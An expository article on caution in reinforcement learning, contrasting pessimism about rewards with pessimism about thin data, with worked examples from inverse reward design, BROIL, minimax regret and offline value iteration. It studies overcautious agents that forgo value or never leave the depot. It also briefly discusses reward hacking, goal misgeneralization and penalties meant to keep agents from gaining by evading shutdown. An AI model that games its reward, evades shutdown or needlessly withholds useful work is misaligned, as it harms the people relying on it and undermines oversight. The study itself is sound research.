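# Pessimism about Values, Pessimism about Dynamics, and the Cost of Overcaution

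## What a cautious learner can be unsure about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback. Pessimism here means choosing as if whatever the agent does not know will turn out badly. In one form, objective pessimism, the agent doubts that the feedback expresses what people want, so it picks the behaviour that does best under the worst, or nearly worst, of the goals they may have had in mind. In the other, coverage pessimism, the agent is unsure what some actions will lead to because it has a fixed record of past behaviour to learn from, so it marks down actions and situations that the record covers poorly.

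Either form of pessimism can prevent a disaster, but an agent that avoids whatever it can't confirm is safe will also avoid some things that were fine. Caution becomes overcaution when the value it loses exceeds the expected harm it prevents.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a town. Human operators have driven it by remote control on several thousand logged trips, and its owner wants to use the log to build a controller that drives the robot automatically. The robot's state at each moment includes its position, its battery charge and the traffic around it. The robot takes an action, such as turning left or waiting, and its state changes. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for every current state and action. After each step, a reward function, which a designer wrote or a model learned, returns a number called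 the reward. In this example, the reward is 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed records, combines these pieces into a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

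Rewards arrive over time, and the discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, says how to add them up. The return is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. The robot has a mild reason to hurry. Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

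The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return when the robot starts in state s and follows that policy. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the robot first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The two obey a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states).

Many algorithms estimate Q and then choose the action with the highest estimate. Because Q is recursive, a wrong belief about where one action leads distorts the estimate for that action and for every earlier state from which the robot might reach it.

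### What will happen, and whether anyone wants it

Levine and colleagues write that the reward function defines what an agent should do and the learning algorithm determines how to do it. The robot's owner can doubt either.

Suppose the log contains no trip through the underpass by the station. The underpass might save four minutes, or it might end in a flight of stairs. This is a question about the town, and a single trip would mostly answer it.

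Now suppose the log contains hundreds of trips across a corner of the park lawn. The robot can predict to the second how long the crossing takes. But the reward function counts only deliveries, and the owner never asked the residents whether they mind tracks in the grass. More trips won't answer that question, because each one just adds another successful delivery with the same reward of 1. The logged reward is a proxy reward, which may differ from the true objective, and the robot can't detect the difference from the log.

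Murphy illustrates the extreme case with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory because the user forgot to state the constraints. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly, and better predictions would only make it more thorough. Some remedies start from the reward function. Inverse reward design, for instance, treats the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer intended.

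An offline learner often has to estimate rewards as well as transitions from its data, so sparse data can leave it unsure what reward it would receive in the underpass. This is still doubt about coverage, because the learner is unsure what the existing reward function would return there. Whether that function is the right one is a separate question, which even data covering every action in every state would not settle.

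The word "value" has two senses here. In reinforcement learning, it is a technical term for expected return. The "pessimistic value estimate" in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) is an estimate of return that the algorithm lowers because the data leave room for error. In "pessimism about values", the word has its everyday sense and refers to the objective, the things people care about. An algorithm that lowers its Q estimate for the underpass therefore produces pessimistic values in the technical sense, but it is pessimistic about the dynamics. The terms "objective pessimism" and "coverage pessimism" avoid this ambiguity.

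### Ignorance and bad luck

Both doubts come from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), not from ordinary randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in this distinction with practical applications of machine learning and their safety requirements.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Someone who flips the coin many times learns its bias ever more precisely, but each new flip stays as unpredictable as the bias makes it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives an example closer to an agent's situation, in which a designer does not know which arcade game the agent will face, and so does not know the game's dynamics. If the game is Tetris, the shape of the next piece is random even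 to someone who knows the rules perfectly.

The robot's uncertainty about the wait at a traffic light comes mostly from chance. It is unsure about the far end of the underpass mostly because it knows too little about it. An owner may reasonably prefer a route with steady travel times, but this is a preference for low risk and will persist however much data the robot collects. Caution that responds to ignorance should fade as the robot learns. It can reduce its doubt about dynamics by making trips through the underpass, and its doubt about values by getting evidence about what the residents want.

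### Three rules for deciding without knowing

An agent that cannot tell which of several situations it is in still needs a rule for choosing actions. The situations that remain plausible given the evidence form the uncertainty set, which may contain reward functions, models of the world, or both. Three rules recur in the literature.

- Maximise the expected value: give each plausible situation a probability and choose the policy with the highest average value.
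- Maximise the worst case, or maximin: choose the policy whose value in its worst plausible situation is highest.
- Minimise the worst regret: for each plausible situation, compute how much value the policy loses compared with the best policy for that situation, and choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

The rules can give three different answers to the same small problem. Suppose a delivery robot finds nobody home. It can leave the parcel at the door, spend time hiding it behind a hedge, or take it back to the depot. The owner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that thieves operate on the street. The payoffs are invented, and each is already averaged over chance events that day.

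| Action | No thieves | Thieves | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the door | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 | 21 |
| Hide behind the hedge | 6 | −6 | 3.6 | −6 | 7 |
| Return to the depot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Expected value favours the door, maximin the depot, and minimax regret the hedge. Only the expected-value rule uses the 20 percent chance of thieves. It switches to the hedge if that chance rises above about 22 percent, and to the depot above about 42 percent. Murphy notes more generally that maximising expected utility requires a prior, which is a probability for each possible world before the data come in, while minimising regret does not.

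Maximin needs no prior, which is convenient when nobody has a good one. But because it ignores probabilities, it sends the parcel back to the depot even if the chance of thieves is one in a million, as long as the uncertainty set includes thieves. Much of the argument about pessimism is therefore about what belongs in that set. Buckman and colleagues recommend choosing the policy that does best in the worst world that remains plausible given the data.

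### Irreversible harm and value forgone

A cautious policy guards against irreversible harm. In a Markov decision process, the simplest example of such harm is entering an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward. A robot that sinks in a river is in such a state. The opposite failure is to miss out on value through too much caution, as when the robot takes a long route every day because nobody recorded data on the short one.

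The two losses are in the same units, so we can roughly compare them. Suppose a bold policy earns 1 point per step, worth 100 in all at γ = 0.99, but has probability p of putting the robot in the river at the start. Its value is 100 × (1 − p). A careful policy earns 0.95 per step and never goes near the water, so its value is 95. The careful policy is better if p is above 5 percent. Below that it is overcautious, provided the lost robot is the only harm.

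That proviso matters a great deal. If the robot knocks someone into the river on its way down, the reward function may not count the injury at all, in which case 95 and 100 are the wrong numbers to compare. Accidents are also easier to notice than overcaution because they get reported. Nobody files a report about faster deliveries that never took place, so a company can run an overcautious policy for years without finding out.

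### Why a fixed dataset makes the choice sharper

In most reinforcement learning, the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A standard approach in this setting is optimism, which means treating an unfamiliar action as better than the evidence suggests. In the simplest version, which Murphy sets out for repeated choices among a few options, the agent adds a bonus of c/√N to its estimate of each action's reward, where N is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant. An action tried once gets a bonus of c, and an action tried a hundred times gets a tenth of that. If the optimism was mistaken, the agent corrects the error by trying the action, getting less reward than expected and lowering its estimate.

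In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset produced by a behaviour policy (here, the human operators). It has no new interaction during training, so it cannot correct its mistakes by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as settings where this approach is useful, because patients, students and customers are part of the environment. Accurate simulators of people are hard to build, and experiments on real people can do serious damage while the algorithm still knows little. Learning from a log of normal operations exposes nobody to new risk. But the conditions that rule out trial and error also make mistakes more harmful after deployment, so the agent's remaining uncertainty is especially dangerous in these settings.

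An offline agent inherits its coverage from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it, whereas an online agent creates coverage by exploring (Steier, 2025, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*). Copying the log would be the safe course, but a policy that improves on the operators who produced it has to do something they did not do. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, but most machine learning tools work best on inputs that resemble their training data.

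Small errors can then compound, because one wrong turn takes the robot into unfamiliar streets, where its training no longer makes it likely to get the next turn right. Levine and colleagues show this for imitation, in which a policy learns to copy the correct action and errs with probability ε on familiar states. If the policy trains only on a fixed set of states, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over a trip of H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also drive and receive the correct action for each new state it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. For a trip of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constant factors.

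Buckman and colleagues offer a starker example with no sequence of steps. An agent must choose one of 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives a reward of 1 in 99 percent of trials, and the others do so in 1 percent. The dataset holds 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the rest. With near certainty, at least one of the 999 bad actions got a 1 on its only trial. Its average in the data is therefore 1, above the first action's average of about 0.99, so an agent that picks the highest average will almost always pick a bad action. An offline agent keeps the action it deploys. An online agent would recover quickly, because only about ten bad actions will have been lucky and a second try would expose nearly all of them. It would return to the good action after about ten wasted turns.

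Distrust of rarely tried actions solves the problem as Buckman and colleagues set it up. But if the familiar action instead paid off half the time and one of the 999 others paid off 99 percent of the time, the same distrust would make the agent miss almost half the reward it could have had on every turn. The dataset would contain only one trial's worth of evidence that a better action exists.

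## Caution when the objective is uncertain

The parcel robot can't learn what the residents want by making more trips across the lawn, so it has to choose a route without knowing how good each one is. The rare actions are different, because more trials would show which of them work well.

To state the problem exactly, describe each policy by a few measurable features, such as the minutes a trip takes and the metres of lawn it crosses. The policy's exposure to a feature, written m, is the expected total amount of that feature, with later amounts discounted. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy π is

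value(π, w) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

where w is the list of weights. The town determines the exposures, and people's wishes determine the weights. Let W be the set of weight lists that remain plausible. Objective pessimism chooses the policy that maximises

the minimum of value(π, w) over all w in W.

A milder version replaces the minimum with the average over the worst few percent of weight lists. Both versions need some evidence to decide what belongs in W.

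### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that she expects to encounter grass and dirt paths. Her reward function favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought of. Her function therefore gives lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that maximises the function literally may drive into it.

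Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chose her proxy reward because it leads to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. Write w̃ for the proxy weights, w* for the true weights, and M̃ for the world in which she designed and tested the robot. The likelihood of the proxy is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals of the trips that a robot optimising w̃ would make in M̃. To evaluate the formula, take a possible proxy, work out how the robot would behave with it in the training world, and score that behaviour by the true weights. The higher the score, the likelier Alice is to write that proxy. The number β says how good she is at her job. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at large β she almost always picks the best one.

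Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a posterior, the probability of each possible list of true weights after seeing the proxy:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. Dividing by Z keeps the formula from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good, so it favours only those under which Alice's proxy beats its alternatives.

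Suppose Alice can write only two proxies. One makes the robot take a dirt path of 10 steps, and the other makes it take a shortcut of 6 steps, 4 of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and β is 0.5. If Alice dislikes grass, and for her each step on it has a reward of −3 instead, the path is worth −10 and the shortcut −14, so she writes the path proxy with probability 88 percent. If she doesn't mind grass, the values are −10 and −6, and the probability is 12 percent. A robot that began with even odds on whether Alice dislikes grass should be 88 percent sure that she does after receiving the path proxy.

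The same calculation shows why the robot learns nothing about lava. The training world contains no lava, so every proxy leads to zero steps on it, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior. The robot correctly ends up confident about grass but still uncertain about lava.

Computing Z exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling a limited number of proxies or by treating the proxy as if it were β demonstrations of good driving. The second approach borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same underlying model, treating the true reward as an unknown random function and the designer's proxy as an approximation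 to it.

### From the posterior to a plan in Lavaland

A robot that maximises average reward over the posterior acts as if it were certain of the average weights, so its uncertainty about lava has no effect on its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample lists of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst-case reward across the sample is highest.

They tried two ways of taking the worst case. One picks a single worst list for the entire route. The other picks a new worst list at every step, which is more pessimistic because the penalties don't all have to come from the same list. The stepwise method proved much more robust. They suspect this is because only a limited number of lists were sampled. The first method protects the whole route only if one sampled list penalizes every dangerous terrain, whereas the stepwise method works if each dangerous terrain is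 penalized by at least one list. If so, some of the extra pessimism makes up for a crude approximation.

Their test world, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. Test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The experiments had four conditions:

- Side effects: the robot can detect lava, but the training maps gave Alice no reason to choose a sensible weight for it.
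- Reward hacking: two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but at test time lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
- Raw observations: the robot has no lava detector and sees 50 numbers for each cell, from which a linear model predicts reward.
- Classified terrain: the robot sees the same numbers, but a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target.

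In the last two conditions, the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer's model learned from 1,000 examples of these terrains. The outcome measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava.

The cautious planner reliably avoided lava in the two simple conditions, while the literal planner often did not. Results with raw observations were much the same. Classified terrain was harder for every method because the classifier had to give lava one of three wrong labels, which was sometimes "target".

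These small 2017 experiments showed that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot to mention. They could not detect overcaution, because a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly and the maps contained no unfamiliar terrain that was good to enter.

### The zero point of reward

In ordinary planning, adding the same constant to the value of every route leaves the best route unchanged. When the objective is uncertain, the constant can differ from one weight list to another, and the worst case depends on these constants. The posterior in inverse reward design is the same whatever the constants are, so it can't be used to determine which ones are right.

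Suppose the parcel robot can cross the lawn or stay on the street. The lawn route is worth 10 if the residents don't mind and 3 if they do. The street route is worth 4 either way.

| Value measured from | Lawn route: don't mind / mind | Street route: don't mind / mind | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original zero | 10 / 3 | 4 / 4 | Street |
| The lawn route | 0 / 0 | −6 / +1 | Lawn |
| The street route | +6 / −1 | 0 / 0 | Street |

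The town and the residents are the same in every row. The reference route always scores zero, so another route can beat it only by being better under every plausible weight list. The choice of reference route therefore determines what the robot does when in doubt.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. If the starting state has zero reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when the posterior is uninformative. If the average features from training have zero reward, it falls back on behaviour similar to what Alice's proxy produced in training. The third option compares each route with all the routes available under the same weights. The training features worked best in their preliminary tests, which they write was probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

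### Why the worst case can paralyse

Suppose the robot knows all its weights except one, which belongs to an unfamiliar feature and may lie anywhere between −c and c. A policy earns g from familiar features and has exposure m to the new one. Its worst-case value is

g + min(w·m) = g − c|m|

because the worst weight is −c when m is positive and +c when m is negative. The good half of the interval has disappeared from the result. The robot will accept a unit of exposure only if it brings more than c in familiar reward, and this holds whether the unfamiliar thing is lava or treasure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a risk-averse robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

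When several unfamiliar features have weights that vary independently, their penalties add up to c(|m₁| + |m₂| + …). If a delivery is worth 10, c is 5, and the only route involves one unit each of three unfamiliar features, the worst case is 10 − 15 = −5. Staying in the depot gets 0, so a robot that maximizes its worst case stays there. In a new town where every street has something unfamiliar, it may never leave the depot.

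*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect in a variant of a classic control problem where exposure can be negative. A cart moves along a track, and its reward is b times its position, with b spread evenly between −1 and 0.2. The average b is −0.4, so expected reward is highest on the left side, where positions are negative. But the reward there is negative if b is 0.2, and the reward on the right is negative if b is −1, so the worst-case solution is to stay in the middle.

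Changing the zero point can replace paralysis with imitation. If the agent measures itself against a demonstrator who earns g′ from familiar features and has exposure e to the unfamiliar one, its worst-case advantage is

(g − g′) − c|m − e|

Now the safe level of exposure is the demonstrator's. Suppose crossing the lawn saves 3 points and involves one unit of exposure, with c = 5. In absolute terms, the worst case is 3 − 5 = −2 for crossing and 0 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. Relative to a demonstrator who crosses, the worst case is 0 for crossing and −3 − 5 = −8 for the detour, so the robot crosses as she did. It can still save time on familiar streets, but it has a reason to match her on everything it doesn't understand, including her mistakes.

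If every weight is uncertain, the agent cannot safely improve on the demonstrator. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) show this in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* for weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The worst-case advantage is then minus the largest gap between the agent's and the demonstrator's exposure to any feature, so it reaches zero only if the agent matches the demonstrator on every feature. They also tested an earlier algorithm that uses this rule on a small grid. Its policy matched the demonstrator's feature averages by moving randomly and did not always reach the exit quickly.

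Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the interval with a statistical assumption. They suppose that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r on the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits, and they plan for the worst reward function with that correlation. Every candidate has the same mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, which settles the zero point and the scale. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the worst-case value of a policy is

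r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(D − P²)

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and D measures how far its visits depart from those of the reference policy. The reference policy scores 0. As with the demonstrator, distrust becomes a penalty for distance, but the agent can earn the right to depart by collecting enough proxy reward. Relative to the proxy, the penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, or about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and 3.2 when r is 0.3.

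On tasks that included simulated traffic, pandemic policy and glucose control, this method had better worst-case reward than an existing method that relies on a single proxy, and its true reward was competitive. The better worst-case reward is partly expected, because the method is trained to maximize what the test measures. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r, and they worry that the method will be too cautious if the set of rewards is too broad. Restricting the set to weighted sums of known features helps, but that version performed worse when the true reward used features it had not seen in training.

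### Between the average and the worst case

Brown and colleagues object to using the same degree of caution everywhere. A self-driving car that meets an unknown object should slow down or steer around it, whereas a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to fear. Their method, known as BROIL, has a dial for this. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

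where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior and ψ(π, R) is the policy's performance under it. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst fraction 1 − α of reward functions, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5 percent. At λ = 1 the agent maximises average performance, and at λ = 0 it looks only at the bad tail. The posterior can come from inverse reward design, from demonstrations or from any other source.

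Unlike maximin, CVaR responds to evidence that a disaster is unlikely, as a navigation task used by Javed and colleagues illustrates. A robot can cut through a grey region that may be easy ground or hide mud and holes. Entering it brings +50 with probability 40 percent, +40 with 30 percent, 0 with 20 percent, −40 with 5 percent and −500 with 5 percent. The average is +5, and the CVaR at α = 0.95 is −500, equal to the worst case. If the chance of −500 fell to 0.1 percent, with the chance of −40 still at 5 percent, the CVaR would rise to about −49, while the worst case would remain −500.

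Where the states are few enough to list and the dynamics are known, BROIL is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its main variables are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. For each sampled reward function Rᵢ, with probability pᵢ, the performance ψᵢ is a weighted sum of these numbers. The program is

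maximise λ·Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ)·[σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0.

At the optimum, σ is the threshold where the bad tail begins, and zᵢ measures how far the policy's performance under reward function i falls below it. To match the dynamics, further constraints require visits to each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the policy. A laptop solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes.

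Brown and colleagues tried this on a factory that can replace machine parts at a fairly predictable cost or let the machines age at a cost that is usually low but occasionally very high. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1, the policy never replaced a part. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of ageing and always did so in the last. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered the expected return but greatly improved returns in the worst cases.

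BROIL can also measure performance relative to a demonstrator, by setting ψ to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues tested this version and the one that uses absolute return on a grid of white and red cells, after one demonstration that stayed on white. At λ = 0, the method's most cautious setting, the safer route depended on how performance was measured. The relative version avoided red entirely. The absolute version took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and a long walk over them could turn out worse than one step on red.

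Javed and colleagues' 2021 method extends BROIL to continuous movement and unknown dynamics. In the navigation task, the robot drove straight through the grey region at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45, and took a longer path around it at low λ. Expected return fell as the tail improved. At λ = 0, however, both expected return and the tail were worse than at λ = 0.2, because training on the tail alone was unstable.

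Caution sometimes improved performance. In another task, a robot learned to collect litter from three comparisons between human-driven runs. A planner that maximised average reward over the posterior collected 1.6 pieces per run and spent 1.2 steps in a forbidden zone. The BROIL robot, which inferred rewards the same way, collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there. The average reward function gave roughly as much weight to standing in the permitted zone as to picking up litter. Some plausible reward functions gave no credit for standing there, or even penalised it, so the BROIL robot, which also had to do well under those, picked up more litter. These figures are for the best λ that Javed and colleagues tried, 0.8. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have trouble finding that setting.

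### Minimising regret instead

Maximin penalizes a policy for a bad outcome even when no policy could have done better. Regan and Boutilier (2012) avoid this in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* by applying the minimax-regret rule to the set of plausible reward functions. Under each reward function, the rule compares a policy only with the best policy for that function.

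Suppose the robot can choose any exposure m between 0 and M to the unfamiliar feature, whose weight is between −c and c. If the weight is c, the robot should have taken all M units, so its regret is c(M − m). If the weight is −c, it should have taken none, so its regret is cm. The larger of these two regrets is smallest at m = M/2, so the robot takes half the maximum exposure under minimax regret, whereas it takes none under maximin.

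That hedge is sensible for a floor pattern but not for lava. If the weight may lie between −a and b, the same reasoning gives an exposure of m = M·b/(a + b), where M is the available exposure. With a possible loss of 100 and a possible gain of 1, the robot takes about 1 percent of the available exposure, or a 1 percent chance of driving into the lava if exposure is all or nothing. Minimax regret treats a missed benefit and a disaster as the same kind of loss, so it protects against the disaster only if the range of weights reflects how bad the disaster would be.

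Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with maximin on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, using yes-or-no questions to narrow the set of plausible rewards. The minimax-regret policies lost far less value under the true reward than the maximin policies. With well-chosen questions, regret fell to zero while about two thirds of the original uncertainty about rewards remained, so most of what the agent didn't know made no difference to what it should do.

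Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. Maximin needed only a pair of linear programs, whereas exact minimax regret was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation kept the average error well under 10 percent. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) narrows the search to policies that are optimal for at least one plausible reward function. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) extends the approach to problems where both costs and dynamics are uncertain, again to avoid overly conservative policies.

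*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the minimax-regret rule to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it in new situations. The paper proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises expected value, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. This is because a large loss in a rare situation has little effect on an average but can determine the largest regret. In experiments on generated grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

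### Caution without a posterior

All of these methods need a set of reward functions that includes something close to the true one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, do without it. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

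where R is the proxy reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and each Qᵢ is the return the agent could get under an auxiliary reward function. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so it carries a penalty even if nobody mentioned vases. The auxiliary functions can be random. In one grid world, five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five test worlds, while an ordinary learner trapped the crate and bumped into a person.

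The absolute value in the formula acts like −c|m|, because it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would not benefit from evading shutdown. Their method can also paralyse the agent. In their worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary return to zero. The net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1.

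Researchers have since applied similar penalties to agents built on language models, although *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that most work on these agents has tested for side effects instead of training against them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty on such harm lowered the harm rate among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. It also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

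*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty weight λ during use, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a harmless one. In a text adventure with ethical choices, an agent without the penalty committed violations in 21.5 percent of steps and earned a reward of 54.0, while always taking the least harmful action earned 35.0. With a target of 15 percent, the adjusted penalty reduced violations to 12.7 percent of steps and earned 55.5. The method relies on observing harm and then correcting for it, so Overman and Bayati do not recommend using it alone for very rare catastrophes.

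## Caution when the data are thin

The robot in Lavaland could predict where each move would lead and was uncertain only about the rewards of different terrain. An offline learner, by contrast, is usually given its reward function but has to guess where many actions lead, because the operators who produced its log seldom or never took them. Coverage pessimism lowers an action's estimated value more when there is less data behind the estimate. The agent then picks the action with the highest adjusted value.

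### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, all worth exactly 0, and has tried each one once. The result of each trial is the action's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each result is an unbiased estimate of the action's value, but the highest of the 100 will average about 2.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 trials of each action, the average overestimate would shrink to about 0.025.

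Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, say this gap arises because the agent uses the same data to estimate the actions' values and to choose an action. If the agent had picked an action before looking at the data, its estimate of that action's value would have been right on average. Jin and colleagues call the effect spurious correlation, and Buckman and colleagues use an older name from decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. The effect does no harm when all the actions are equally good, but in Buckman and colleagues' example with 1,000 actions, it made the agent pass over a well-tested good action for a bad one that had once given a good result by luck.

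Over many steps, the recursion for Q carries an overestimate back to earlier states, and the agent plans its route towards the mistake.

Overestimates also do more damage than underestimates. Buckman and colleagues prove that an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate has a regret of at most

min over policies of (shortfall from the best policy + underestimate) + max over policies of (overestimate)

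The first term is small if the agent has a fairly accurate estimate of just one good policy, but the second is small only if the agent doesn't greatly overestimate any policy. An agent can therefore gain by lowering its uncertain estimates, even though this makes many of them too low. Buckman and colleagues argue that ordinary learners will often do about as badly as this bound allows, because most tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones, and a dataset contains little information about most of them.

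### A choice between two arms

The simplest case has a single state and a few actions. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and call the actions arms. Suppose each pull of an arm gives a reward between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the average of n pulls:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The true mean lies within this margin of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.

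| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls in the data | 10,000 | 4 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Margin | 0.014 | 0.679 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.686 | 0.121 |

A greedy agent compares the averages and picks arm 2, while a cautious agent compares the lower bounds and picks arm 1. If arm 1's true mean is 0.70 and arm 2's is 0.80, the cautious agent loses 0.10 per pull. If arm 2's true mean is instead 0.20, which is inside its interval, the greedy agent loses 0.50 per pull. If these were the only two possibilities, the greedy choice would be better on average only when the probability of 0.80 was above five in six.

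The cautious agent needs a lot of evidence to switch arms. If arm 2 kept averaging 0.80, its lower bound would overtake arm 1's only after 143 pulls. An offline agent will never make those pulls, so it could keep choosing arm 1 and losing 0.10 each time indefinitely.

The 95 percent applies to each arm separately. To be 95 percent confident that the margins of 1,000 arms all hold at once, the agent can divide δ by 1,000. This raises the margin for 10,000 pulls only from 0.014 to 0.023, because δ is inside a logarithm. These wider margins are enough to solve Buckman and colleagues' problem, where the good action paid off in about 99 percent of 10,000 trials and each of the 999 bad ones had a single trial. The good action has a lower bound of about 0.97, while a bad action whose one trial paid 1 has a margin of 2.3 and a lower bound below zero.

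Jiang and Xie point out that an agent can also be cautious about regret, which can lead to a different choice. With the intervals in the table, an agent that maximises its worst-case reward always picks arm 1, which risks a regret of 0.31 because arm 2 might be worth 1. Always picking arm 2 risks a regret of 0.59. An agent that picks arm 2 at random about 35 percent of the time limits its expected regret to about 0.21 in every plausible case.

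### Penalties that add up along a route

Jin and colleagues extend the lower bound to many steps with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. It starts from the last step of a task and works backwards, computing for each state and action

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated next value − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is the penalty. The value of a state is the Q of its best action, and the algorithm passes this value back to the step before. It also keeps each Q between zero and the most reward the agent could still collect. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, it covers the error in the other two terms for every state and action. Each value then starts from a next value that is already too low, so the result stays a lower bound all the way back to the start.

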